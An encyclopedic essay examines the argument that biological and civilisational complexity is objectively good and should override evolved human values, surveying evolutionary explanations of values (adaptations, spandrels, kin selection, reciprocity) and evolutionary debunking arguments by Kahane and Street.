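# Complexity as an objective good, and whether evolved values must give way to it

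## The argument and the terms it uses

Some philosophers, systems theorists and computer scientists hold that the complexity of living things, and of the societies and works they produce, is good in itself. In their view, a rainforest, a symphony or a body of mathematics has value because of its rich structure and the long process that produced it, and its destruction would be a loss even if nobody minded. A separate idea, from evolutionary biology, is that people want food, status, love and the safety of their children because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants than those who didn't. Together, these ideas lead to an argument that human wants should give way to the growth of complexity wherever they conflict with it.

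Attempts to connect ethics with evolution go back to Charles Darwin, who in 1871 traced the human conscience to the instincts of social animals. Since then the name "evolutionary ethics" has covered two projects: explaining why people make the moral judgements they do, and looking to evolution for guidance on which judgements to make. The argument about complexity draws on both. It begins with an explanation of where human values come from and ends with an instruction about what to do:

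1. Natural selection explains our subjective values, either directly or as side effects of other traits.
2. Values with that origin have no authority of their own.
3. The perpetuation of biological and civilisational complexity is objectively good.
4. Where this objective good conflicts with our subjective values, the objective good overrides them.

The conclusion is that we ought to perpetuate complexity even at the expense of what we want, enjoy or approve of. This four-step argument is a reconstruction from premises that writers on evolution and on complexity have supplied separately, for their own purposes. Few of them accept all four steps.

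### What the terms mean

A thing has subjective value when some being desires, enjoys or approves of it. A child's worn-out teddy bear, for example, is valuable only because the child is attached to it. A thing has objective value when it is valuable regardless of what anyone desires, enjoys or approves of. Examples of objective value are harder to agree on, but parents who make a reluctant teenager finish school often believe that an education is good for her even if she never comes to want it, and would be good for her even if they stopped caring.

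Biologists sometimes use the word "value" more loosely. Elżanowski distinguishes "teleonomic" values, which natural selection maintains automatically, from subjective values, which a subject assigns to the goals of its own actions. A plant that grows towards the light has a goal in the teleonomic sense without wanting anything. Such a goal is not yet an objective value, because the fact that selection maintains it does not show that reaching it is good.

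A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. A bus ticket to visit a friend is valuable as a means, while the afternoon with the friend is valuable for its own sake. This distinction is independent of the one between subjective and objective value. The friend's company can be valuable for its own sake even if it is valuable only because someone enjoys it, and a person may think a vaccine is objectively good but only as a means to health.

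A goal or rule has normative authority when it gives an agent a real reason to follow it, whether or not the agent cares about it. A neighbour's home-made "no parking" sign may have the same wording as the council's official one, but most drivers think only the council's sign gives them a reason to park elsewhere, even if they want the space. Denying that evolved values have authority means treating them like the neighbour's sign, because on this view feeling drawn to follow them gives us no reason to do so.

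Natural selection is the process in which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more offspring. *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (Stewart, 2008) explains how this process produces desires. Individuals whose genes dispose them to get more food, status or mates have more surviving offspring, so those genes spread. In simpler animals the result is fixed behaviour. More complex animals instead have desires, which feel pleasant to satisfy and unpleasant to leave unsatisfied, and they have to work out how to satisfy them. Stewart's examples are the pleasure of sex and the shame that deters people from ruining their reputation. A taste for sweet things also fits this account, since it led our ancestors to ripe fruit and persists now that it leads to tooth decay. The phrase "side effects" in the first premise allows for what biologists call spandrels, traits that arose as by-products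 of other traits and were never selected for themselves.

Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving copies of its genes, including copies that its relatives carry. It is not the same as health or strength. A childless aunt who helps raise four nieces and nephews may have higher fitness than a marathon runner with no family.

Moral realism is the view that some moral or evaluative claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Two people may agree that it is wrong to cheat an old man of his savings and still disagree about realism. One thinks the cheating would be wrong even if everybody approved, while the other thinks its wrongness consists in people's feelings or agreements. Some opponents of realism hold instead that all moral claims are false. The claim that complexity is objectively good depends on some kind of realism, because if nothing is good independently of attitudes,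 neither is complexity.

### Who supplies the premises

Evolutionary biologists and psychologists supply the account of where our values come from. *Evolution and Value* (Ayala, 2014) opens with the biologist G. G. Simpson's remark that human "ethicizing is a biological adaptation". Simpson's remark is about the practice of judging things right or wrong. The first premise also covers what people judge to be right or wrong, as well as values outside morality, such as the economic, aesthetic and gastronomic values Ayala lists.

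The step from values' evolutionary origin to their lack of authority comes from evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that a belief loses its justification if evolution would have produced it whether or not it were true. *Paradox and Tragedy in Human Morality* gives a far-reaching version. It argues that traditional ethics postulates a good independent of all particular desires, and that evolutionary biology exposes the tendency to believe in such a good as a kind of territorial strategy of the mind.

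The claim that complexity is good comes from complexity ethicists. In their 2019 chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye look for an ethics that any valuing agent could adopt, whether human, robot or extraterrestrial. They base it on the intrinsic value of organised complexity, meaning rich structure that takes a long process to produce, as opposed to randomness. They measure this complexity by logical depth, a mathematical quantity defined without reference to minds. The measurement therefore does not depend on anyone's attitudes, but it does not follow that the value of complexity is independent of them too. Vidal and Delahaye allow their idea to be used normatively, to say what agents should value, or descriptively, to help explain what agents already value. Only the normative use yields the third premise.

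Vidal and Heylighen, in *Ethics and complexity*, mention "a few authors" who have explored a universal ethics, starting variously from the evolution and development of the universe, thermodynamics, theoretical computer science, or how to treat extraterrestrial life. Amateur philosophers have arrived at similar ideas. In *Earth's evolution contains ethical principles*, a post on an internet philosophy forum, Seeker25 (2024) lists long-run trends in the Earth's history, including more life, more diversity and increasing complexity, and proposes that whatever fits these trends is good, whatever opposes them is bad, and everything else is indifferent. Seeker25 considers complexity good because evolution has tended towards it, whereas Vidal and Delahaye consider a complex thing valuable because of the work that went into its structure, which would make it valuable even in a universe where complexity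 was declining.

One consideration overrides another if it takes priority when they conflict, and it may do so always or only when the stakes are large enough. Helping a stranger, for example, overrides a lunch appointment if the stranger is injured and needs driving to hospital, but not if they have dropped a glove. Vidal and Delahaye come close to the stronger claim, that complexity always takes priority, when they suggest that the rise of organised complexity could replace human happiness as the quantity that utilitarians try to maximise. If complexity were the only thing to maximise, happiness would matter only as far as it increased complexity.

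Stewart's position is the closest to the argument as a whole. He and Vidal belong to the same research group on evolution and complexity at the Free University of Brussels. In his manifesto, he calls on humanity to take charge of its own evolution. He attributes our desires to natural selection and the social conditioning layered on top of it. He calls what we take to be valuable "an illusion produced by evolution", and compares people who go on pursuing evolved goals to a wind-up toy soldier that has fallen on its back and keeps marching. He thinks these goals must give way to new ones that serve the future success of life. He would keep the emotions, which he regards as a source of energy and a quick judge of complicated situations, but wants people to train them to support the new goals.

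Stewart takes a different approach to the third premise, however. Critics of evolutionary ethics object that facts alone cannot establish what we ought to do. He replies that he derives his "oughts" from other "oughts" combined with facts. People already favour life over death and oblivion, he argues, and life on Earth will not last unless humanity deliberately advances evolution, so they have reason to advance it. He accepts that someone who would be unmoved by the end of all life will not adopt this goal. He concentrates on the scale on which living things cooperate and on "evolvability", the capacity to discover effective adaptations, rather than on complexity itself, although he does describe evolution as a sequence of increasingly complex outcomes.

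### Three senses of "perpetuating"

Perpetuating complexity can mean preserving what exists, increasing it, or sustaining the process that produces it. These are roughly like a household's savings, income and earning power. The three are connected, but a person can give up one for another, for example by spending her savings on a training course to raise her earning power.

Vidal and Delahaye make nearly the same distinctions with three imperatives: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it. They count protecting endangered species, monuments and works of art as preservation, along with backing up data. Preservation may mean keeping a thing's function rather than its structure, since later computers can do everything that vacuum-tube machines could. The number of copies also matters, since destroying one of a hundred copies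 of a book is less serious than destroying the last.

Increase means new structure, such as a newly proved theorem or a newly written symphony. It usually depends on preservation, because deeply complex things cannot appear suddenly and have to build on earlier ones.

Recursive promotion concerns the supporting arrangements, and Vidal and Delahaye describe it as a ladder. On the first rung, a composer writes a piece. On the second, she records it so that it will not disappear. On the third, someone funds a library to keep recordings, and on the fourth, someone helps a government raise the taxes that pay for libraries. What matters on the upper rungs need not be complex, so a library's security system deserves support even though it has little complexity of its own. This imperative is somewhat wider than keeping the productive process going, since it also covers arrangements that only protect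 what others have made.

Other writers put the process first. *Aliveness*, a framework published online, defines its central idea as the capacity of a goal-directed system to generate and sustain "negentropic potential", roughly the potential for order, over very long periods. Such a capacity can survive the loss of almost everything it has produced. Stewart (2010) argues in *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* that life moves along its trajectory unaided for a long time, but that past a certain point evolution advances only if organisms appear that decide to advance it.

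The three aims of preserving, augmenting and promoting complexity can recommend different acts. In the nineteenth century mathematicians compiled large tables of prime numbers. Modern algorithms produce primes so quickly that Vidal and Delahaye think it now makes more sense to delete such tables than to store them, though someone who aimed only to preserve complexity would regret the loss. If only preservation matters, a democracy and a dictatorship of equal complexity rank equally. Vidal and Delahaye would rank them by their capacity to produce more complexity, and they expect the democracy to rank higher. They also grant that preserving may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting. In the manifesto Stewart goes much further and looks forward to life that will "repeatedly sacrifice what it is for what it can become". A conservationist and someone who shares Stewart's hope could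 both call complexity good and still disagree about whether to save a particular species, including our own.

The phrase "biological and civilisational" also covers two kinds of complexity that can conflict. A city that spreads into a forest adds civilisational complexity but reduces biological complexity, and the premise includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

### How far the premises stand apart

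The claims about complexity do not logically depend on the claims about evolution. If perpetuating complexity is objectively good and that good overrides our wants, then our wants must give way wherever they came from. The evolutionary premises make this overriding easier to accept. An objective good that had to compete with human happiness on equal terms might well lose. But if happiness matters to us only because caring about it helped our ancestors to breed, and if that origin deprives it of authority, then nothing with authority competes with the objective good.

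A person can accept any step of the argument and still reject the next. A mother can fully accept the evolutionary explanation of her love for her son and still think she has excellent reason to look after him. Someone can also believe that complexity is objectively good without believing that it overrides anything else, just as people who value historic buildings may still vote to pull one down for a hospital.

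Vidal and Delahaye show that one can consider complexity good without dismissing evolved values. They accept that pleasure and pain evolved to secure survival and reproduction, and they count this in favour of both feelings, because survival preserves a complex organism and reproduction passes on its genetic information. Happiness is not the foundation of their ethics, but they value it because it helps people develop themselves and their relationships.

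The opposite combination is equally possible: someone can agree that evolved values have no authority and find nothing objective to replace them. *Paradox and Tragedy in Human Morality* points towards this position. It argues against any absolute good, meaning any value that stands above all particular desires, and the objective value of complexity would be such a value.

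## Whether human values are adaptations or by-products

The argument's first premise is that natural selection explains our subjective values, either directly or as side effects of other traits. Only one of these explanations can be right for any single value. If people love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, that love is an adaptation. But if people enjoy music only because brains that evolved for other purposes happen to respond to it, that enjoyment is a by-product that selection never favoured.

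The two explanations are easy to confuse because "side effect of evolution" has both a loose and a strict sense. Natural selection has no foresight, so in the loose sense everything it has produced, including the eye, is a side effect of some organisms leaving more offspring than others. In the strict sense, a side effect is a trait that came along with another trait that selection favoured. Someone who calls morality "a mere by-product of evolution" and then adds that it exists only to spread our genes has given two incompatible explanations of it.

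### Spandrels and exaptations

The word "spandrel" comes from architecture. Builders who rest a dome on four round arches get tapering triangular spaces where neighbouring arches meet, whether or not they have a use for them. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists in England and the United States had spent forty years dividing organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each one. If a trait looked imperfect, biologists explained it as a compromise between competing adaptations, so imperfection never counted against the method. "Panglossian" refers to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought that noses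 existed to hold up spectacles. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider that a trait might follow from the way the whole organism is built.

Gould's favourite example was the snail's shell. It grows as a tube that winds around an axis, leaving a hollow along the axis. A few species brood their eggs in the hollow, but thousands of others have it and don't use it, so brooding cannot be the reason it exists.

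The few species that do use the hollow illustrate exaptation, a word Gould and Vrba (1982) coined in *Exaptation* for a feature that now raises fitness although selection did not build it for its present role. One of their examples comes from Darwin. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull let the head squeeze through the birth canal, but they probably did not evolve for this, because young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have them too.

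An exaptation can begin as a spandrel, as Darwin thought the gaps in the skull did, or as an adaptation for something else. Gould and Vrba's example of the second kind is feathers, which on a common view first kept small dinosaurs warm and only later helped their descendants fly. They predicted that finding a feathered running dinosaur would settle the matter. Since the 1990s, fossil hunters in China have found several feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

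Some biologists think the term "exaptation" was a mistake. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that a change like that of penguins' wings, from flying to swimming, doesn't need its own word. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that every adaptation would count as an exaptation if traced back far enough, since its predecessors did some other job or none. In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), Buss, Haselton and colleagues accept that the difference between adaptations and exaptations may be one of degree, but still find it useful. If feathers began as insulation, for example, that would explain why they have features that hold in heat and do nothing for flight.

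Dennett's point also matters for values because a value may have a mixed history. Suppose humans first responded to rhythm by accident, and parents who sang to their babies later raised more of them because the babies slept better. The original response would be a by-product, while any later refinement of it would be an adaptation. The two explanations exclude each other only for the same feature at the same stage of its history.

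### How biologists tell them apart

The main test of whether a trait is an adaptation is how well it fits its supposed function. Following the biologist George Williams, Buss and colleagues look for complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability and precision. An eye, for example, has many parts in an exact arrangement, and almost no other arrangement would allow sight. Such a structure is extremely unlikely to arise by chance or as a by-product of something else. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, treat this special design as one of two essential features of an adaptation, along with a contribution to fitness.

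A by-product should lack this kind of design, but anyone who calls a trait a by-product also needs to identify the adaptation it accompanies and explain why the two go together. This is easy for the belly button, which is left over from the umbilical cord, and for the whiteness of bones, which comes from the calcium that makes them strong, but much harder for a love of poetry.

Development also provides evidence, since an adaptation should appear reliably at the right time of life in most members of the species. It need not be present at birth. Babies take about a year to walk, and which language they speak depends on their experience. So a value that someone had to learn may still be an adaptation, or the ability to learn it may be.

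Comparing species can reveal whether a trait is older than its supposed function, as it did with the skull, and can also suggest a different cause for the trait. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris that looks almost exactly like a penis, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk concluded that the organ had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that it was instead a by-product of the male hormones that make females large and dominant. In 1979 two researchers found that female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males. In two related species, whose females are not dominant and have no such organ, females had much lower levels than males. This fits the by-product explanation, but Gould and Vrba admit that it isn't proof, since selection could have raised the hormone levels because they produced the organ.

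Biologists can calculate which behaviour would leave the most descendants and check whether animals behave that way. A correct prediction is impressive when it is precise, and especially when nobody would have made it without the calculation.

None of these tests is decisive on its own. A trait that is useful today may have arisen for another reason, and one that is useless or harmful today may once have been useful, as a taste for fat probably was when food was scarce. Poor design doesn't rule out adaptation either. Hedgehogs roll into a ball when a car approaches because the behavior evolved as a defense against predators, and selection has not had time to change it since cars appeared.

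A researcher whose adaptive hypothesis fails can also propose another one. Buss and colleagues give the female orgasm as an example. If it turned out not to help sperm reach the egg, it might still help a woman judge a partner, and if that failed too, it might be a by-product of a body plan that women share with men. In *Adaptationism* (2003), Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews accept that anyone who calls a trait a spandrel must therefore first test and reject the adaptive explanations. But *Towards an evolutionary pluralism?* (2002) criticises researchers on human behaviour for tending to treat adaptive hypotheses as established before the relevant disciplines agree on the evidence.

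It is harder to test whether a value is an adaptation or a by-product than to test the same thing about a physical trait. Desires leave no fossils, and we can only infer what a chimpanzee cares about from what it does.

### Gould and Pinker on the human mind

In June 1997 Gould published two articles on what he called "Darwinian fundamentalism". He accused evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind by the problems our ancestors faced, of seeing adaptations everywhere. He suggested that natural selection had made the human brain large but that most of what the brain can do might be spandrels, or by-products. He had earlier given religion, reading, writing, the fine arts, commerce and war as examples. That October, The New York Review of Books printed a reply by the psychologist Steven Pinker, together with Gould's answer.

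Pinker's central argument starts from a premise Gould accepted, that only natural selection is known to produce complex organs that work well. The brain judges distances, recognises faces, works out what other people are thinking and balances competing demands, all in real time. It shows the same signs of good design as the eye, so selection should explain much of it too.

Pinker also thought that spandrels explained less than Gould supposed. The hollow in a snail's shell became a brood chamber only because natural selection altered the snail's body and nervous system to make use of it. Humans are clever enough to find uses for spandrels within a lifetime, as when we rest spectacles on our noses, but a theory of how the mind evolved has to explain where this cleverness came from. Pinker considered the brain's size the real by-product. A large brain needs a lot of energy and makes childbirth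 dangerous, so he thought selection must have favoured better thinking, which happened to need more tissue.

Gould replied that Pinker had confused complexity with adaptation. A complex thing may have many parts that did not arise by selection, even if selection later improved some of them. His example was the knowledge that we will die. This knowledge seems unlikely to be the reason consciousness evolved, but a creature conscious enough to plan for the future will probably discover it. Gould thought the discovery might have inspired religion.

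Gould is right that a trait's later usefulness does not reveal its origin, and Pinker is right that "the brain is large" does not explain why people have the particular interests they do. Buss and colleagues distinguish traits that natural selection modified for a new use from traits that were put to a new use without such modification. Selection modified feathers after they became useful for flight, but reading is too recent for selection to have modified the abilities it uses. People took up reading because of motives they already had, so a full explanation has to include those motives as well as the abilities.

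Gould and his opponents also disagreed less about values than their tone suggests. Pinker wrote that the most popular view in evolutionary psychology is that art, music, religion, science and dreams are spandrels. So even Gould's opponents did not claim that selection directly favoured everything people care about.

Buss and colleagues made a more practical case for looking for adaptations. They listed thirty findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation and selection, and found none that came from thinking about spandrels or exaptations. This shows that adaptive hypotheses are good at suggesting experiments. It is weaker evidence that most human traits are adaptations, because a trait with no function gives researchers fewer predictions to test.

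### Kinship, favours and cooperation

Many of our values concern the welfare of other people, which at first seems a strange thing for selection to favour. The British biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 how it could happen among relatives. A gene that disposes its bearer to help a relative will tend to spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is how many fewer surviving children the helper has as a result of helping, and *b* is how many more the relative has. The relatedness *r* is the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. It is one half for a full sister, one quarter for a half-sister and one eighth for a first cousin.

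Suppose a woman carries one copy of a rare gene that makes her help her sister, and that as a result she has one fewer child and her sister raises three more. Each of her own children would have had a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, so the gene loses half a copy on average. Her sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying it, so each of her sister's children has a one-in-four chance, and the three extra children carry three quarters of a copy on average. The gain is larger than the loss, so the gene spreads. If the help had produced only one extra child, the gene would have lost half a copy and gained only a quarter, and it would have died out.

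The rule gives the same answers more quickly, since half of three is more than one and half of one is less. If the woman were helping a first cousin, her sacrifice would have to produce more than eight extra children. The rule predicts that people will be more willing to sacrifice for close relatives than for distant ones, and more willing when they give up little or do a lot of good. People can behave this way without doing the calculation, as long as they feel more strongly about their sisters than about their cousins.

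Relatedness depends on sharing the genes that vary within our own population, because a gene that everyone already has cannot become more common, however much its bearers help one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* mentions that we share 95 per cent of our genes with chimpanzees, but that doesn't make a chimpanzee closer to us than a sister.

Between strangers *r* is close to zero, so their cooperation needs a different explanation. In 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed that selection could favour helping those who are likely to return the help. Suppose the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Two neighbours who exchange favours each end up 2 better off. A cheat who takes a favour and gives nothing back gains 3, but gets no more favours from a neighbour who helps only those who help him.

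Whether cheating is better than helping depends on the chance *w* that the two will meet again after each exchange. Mutual help is worth *b* − *c* each time, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole relationship, whereas the cheat gets *b* once. Helping is better when *wb* > *c*, which looks like Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. In the neighbours' case, that chance must be more than one in three. Gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats are the sort of feelings that would keep people in such relationships, but the calculation shows only that these feelings would have been useful.

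Earlier evolutionary accounts of morality mostly covered only kinship and reciprocity. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) proposed that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to several problems of cooperation. They took these problems from the theory of non-zero-sum games, which are situations where the people involved can gain or lose together. For example, two fishermen who want the same spot will both suffer if they fight over it, and a rule that the first to arrive keeps the spot lets them avoid the fight.

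They inferred from such problems that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They then examined anthropologists' records of sixty societies to see how people regarded each one. Whitehouse explains in his book *Inheritance*, quoted in Vridar's *Universals of morality without god* (2024), that a society qualified only if at least 1,200 pages had been written describing its culture.

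Curry and colleagues found that every recorded moral attitude to the seven behaviours was favourable. Most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often in every region of the world. The researchers conclude that the seven are plausible candidates for universal moral rules.

This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but it doesn't show that the approval is an adaptation. The theory allows for cultural solutions as well as biological ones, and societies that face the same problems may well arrive at the same rules independently, just as many of them invented boats. The study was also not designed to test whether all morality is about cooperation, so moral views on food taboos or cruelty to animals may need another explanation. Nor can we infer from people's general approval of two behaviours what they will do when the two conflict.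 For example, a magistrate who believes in both loyalty to family and fair treatment still has to decide what to do when her nephew is fined.

### Morality as a product of intelligence and culture

The biologist Francisco Ayala thinks that the ability to make moral judgements follows from human intelligence. It requires, he says, the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, to judge some consequences better than others, and to choose between courses of action. For example, pulling a trigger is a moral matter only for someone who knows that the bullet may kill, can prefer that it doesn't, and is able not to shoot.

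Ayala traces these abilities to toolmaking. Once our ancestors walked upright, their hands were free to make things, and selection favoured those who could see that a sharp stone was a means of cutting meat. Seeing a means to an end requires imagining something that hasn't happened yet. On this account, selection favoured intelligence because it made people better at using tools, and the same intelligence made them capable of moral judgement. That would make moral judgement a by-product, although Simpson calls it an adaptation in the remark that opens Ayala's essay.

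Ayala instead thinks that the norms by which people judge right and wrong come from culture, as their languages do. Evolution gave humans the capacity to speak, but it did not decide whether they would speak Spanish or Chinese. Moral norms vary between societies and can change within a lifetime, which is far too fast for genetic evolution. He accepts that some norms may lead people to have fewer children, but thinks a society whose norms ran completely against human biology would not last.

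His account of norms is more convincing than his account of the capacity for moral judgement. Intelligence may be necessary for that capacity but not sufficient. Some psychopaths can foresee that a fraud will ruin a pensioner, and can prefer one outcome to another, yet they feel no guilt about the fraud. Something besides intelligence seems to make other people care.

In his 2008 essay *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that humans have either inborn moral rules or a special mental faculty that evolved for learning them. In his view, children acquire morality through emotions that also have other uses. When a child hits his brother, his parents punish him, show disappointment, or point out that his brother is crying. The child gradually comes to associate hitting with fear, sadness and sympathy, and so to think that it is wrong. Psychopaths fail to learn this, he argues,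 because their emotions are shallow in general, so there is no need to suppose they lack a moral faculty.

Prinz also answers those who point to universal rules, arguing that the need to live together can explain what moral codes have in common. Every society restricts killing, and one that let its members kill each other freely would soon fall apart, but societies have disagreed enormously about whom one may kill. The same reasoning could explain the agreement that Curry and his colleagues found.

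People who believe in an inborn moral sense can reply that learning and evolution often work together. Humans may learn especially readily to fear snakes, even in cities, where cars and electrical sockets are far more dangerous. If children learned rules against hurting people much more easily than equally well-taught rules about which hand to eat with, that would count against Prinz's view. Even if he is right, sympathy and the fear of losing a parent's affection may be adaptations, which would make morality a by-product of traits that selection favoured.

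### Why selection did not give us a wish for fitness

Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet hardly anyone cares about spreading their genes. People use contraception without feeling that it defeats the purpose of sex, and few men would consider donating to a sperm bank their greatest achievement. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, uses this apparent puzzle to explain what kind of motives evolution produces.

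He imagines a creature that cares only about its fitness. It would eat because it knew it needed food to reproduce, and would refuse sweets as soon as they harmed its fitness. It would never invent contraception such as the condom. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden, and would then kill herself. Such a creature seems possible in principle.

Evolution did not produce a direct desire for descendants, partly because animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about the distant future. An animal in autumn cannot work out that sugar will become fat, that the fat will keep it alive through the winter, and that it will then be able to mate in spring. But if fruit tastes good, the animal only has to find more fruit. Selection could therefore favour rewards for things that were close at hand and that usually led to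 descendants in the end.

Evolution later added human reasoning to this system. Selection changes what already exists in small steps and cannot redesign a brain from scratch, so people used their new intelligence to get what they already found rewarding. The idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and a brain that aimed at fitness without a good understanding of what makes reproduction succeed would have done badly. Yudkowsky describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire". Humans want food, sex, status and friends, love their children, and enjoy learning and dancing, each for its own sake.

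Because these desires are separate from fitness, they persist even when satisfying them no longer increases it. People can also come to desire things that did not exist when the underlying drives evolved. The liking for sweetness may be an adaptation, but the liking for chocolate cake was not itself selected for. Many ordinary values are probably also old drives directed at new things. Yudkowsky counts the tastes for novelty, elegance and complexity among those that evolved. If he is right, the first premise applies to the enjoyment of complexity as much as to the enjoyment of cake.

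### Four values compared

Love of one's own children is the clearest case of an adaptation. Hamilton's rule predicts it, since children are as closely related to their parents as full siblings are to each other and gain far more from help. It appears reliably in humans, and other mammals also feed and defend their young. Buss and colleagues cite a finding that stepchildren suffer abuse at forty times the rate of other children, although researchers have disputed the size of this difference and most step-parents are not abusive. Adoptive parents' love, which is often just as strong, is a by-product of this adaptation. It probably arises because the feeling responds to living with a small, dependent child rather than to shared genes.

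The evidence on fairness is more mixed. Reciprocity can lead selection to favour anger at people who take without giving, and two of the seven behaviours that Curry and his colleagues studied, returning favours and dividing disputed resources, are close to what we call fairness. But people disagree about what a fair division is. A family sharing out an inheritance may argue over whether to split the money equally or give most of it to the daughter who nursed her father or to the son who is out of work. It seems likely that resentment of cheats is an adaptation and that culture supplies much of the standard for who counts as a cheat.

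Music is more likely to be a by-product, but this is far from certain. Nobody has established that it solved a problem of survival or reproduction, and people differ much more in musical ability than in typical adaptations such as sight. Pleasure in music could come from hearing, language and pattern detection, all of which have obvious uses. But Darwin thought that music began in courtship, and others have suggested that it soothed infants or bound groups together. Andrews and colleagues would require us to rule out these explanations before calling music a spandrel, and no one has done so.

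Abstract impartiality, the belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as one's own or one's child's, is the value that natural selection is least likely to have favoured directly. Someone who sends a month's wages to people on another continent helps no relatives and can expect nothing in return, so *rb* and *wb* are both far below *c*. The belief also spread too recently and too unevenly for a genetic change to explain it. Ayala mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's observation that people have gradually widened the range of beings whose interests they count as equal to their own.

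It is less clear what explains impartiality. One possibility is that sympathy evolved for family and neighbours, and that people who could reason noticed no relevant difference between a neighbour's pain and a stranger's. Another is that generosity to strangers earns the giver a useful reputation, though this explains anonymous donations less well. If the first explanation is right, selection accounts for the sympathy and the ability to reason, but a full explanation of the belief in impartiality must also include the reasoning that led people to it.

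## Whether an evolved origin discredits a value

Tracing the belief in impartiality to sympathy and reasoning explains why people hold it, but does not show whether they are right to. The argument's second premise, that values with an evolved origin have no authority of their own, therefore needs separate support. Evolutionary debunking arguments are the obvious source.

### The form of a debunking argument

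Judging a belief by its cause is usually a mistake. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, whose ideas about alienation may have come from self-loathing caused by a painful skin disease. Even if they did, we would still have to examine his reasons to find out whether he was right.

But some causes do discredit a belief. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that his business partner is honest, he has no justification for the result, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the partner had done. Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, calls such a process "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. He reduces debunking arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

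1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is off track.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The evolutionary version of the argument can be applied to the belief that we owe more to our own children than to other people's. The causal premise is that the belief seems obvious to us because parents who favoured their own children left more descendants. The epistemic premise is that selection would have favoured the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises are true, the belief is unjustified unless something else supports it.

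The causal premise has to claim more than that evolution played a part in our holding a value, because causes that track the truth often play a part too. It has to claim that evolution left no room for them. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a father might believe he has a special duty to his child because children do badly when nobody in particular is responsible for them, and he is responsible for her because he brought her into the world. If these reasons are what keep him convinced, it hardly matters that he was inclined to agree with them from the start.

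The debunker can then ask why the father thinks that children's welfare matters, or that people are responsible for what they bring about. Eventually he will run out of reasons and rely on something that just seems right to him. Kahane thinks debunking arguments are strongest here, because the father has no further reason to replace the discredited one.

Even then, the argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the father has no justification for believing that he owes his daughter more than he owes a stranger's child. It does not show that the belief is false, and he has no justification for believing the opposite either. Similarly, a judge who throws out a confession because the police obtained it by threats has not found the accused innocent. A debunking argument therefore doesn't establish the second premise, that evolved values have no authority, because it shows at most that we can't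 tell whether they have any.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street applies this kind of reasoning to all values, not only moral ones. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against realism about value, the view that values do not depend on people's attitudes. These attitudes include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements.

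Street begins with how natural selection has influenced what we value. People nearly everywhere think that their own survival matters, that they should return favours, and that they have special obligations to their children. She asks us to imagine creatures with the opposite values, who think that someone's kindness is a reason to harm him, and who would have left few descendants.

Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies that other animals share, and she does not suppose that genes contain judgements like "one ought to return favours". When one chimpanzee grooms another, the groomed chimpanzee seems to feel that this calls for something in return. When our ancestors acquired language and could reflect, they formed judgements that largely endorsed what they already felt. If we had evolved to be more like lions, a man might feel required to kill his stepchildren, and their mother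 might not hold it against him.

Realists must say how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. Suppose they say there is no relation. Then selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. There are so many possible values that it would be astonishing if selection had happened to give us the true ones, so most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong. Street considers this conclusion far-fetched, and most realists would agree.

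If realists say instead that there is a relation, Street argues that they must hold that our ancestors left more descendants because they could recognise truths about value. She calls this the tracking account. It is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to compete with others, and she thinks it loses to what she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, the judgement that one should return favours was useful because it made people return favours, whether or not the judgement was true. It linked a situation to a helpful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove.

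The adaptive link account is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because we can see how an animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is hard to see what would happen to one that failed to notice an independent fact about goodness. The account also explains mistaken judgements as well as those we want to keep. People everywhere tend to think that outsiders matter less than members of their own group. This tendency probably directed help towards relatives and people who could return it. A realist who thinks the judgement is false cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors saw that it was true.

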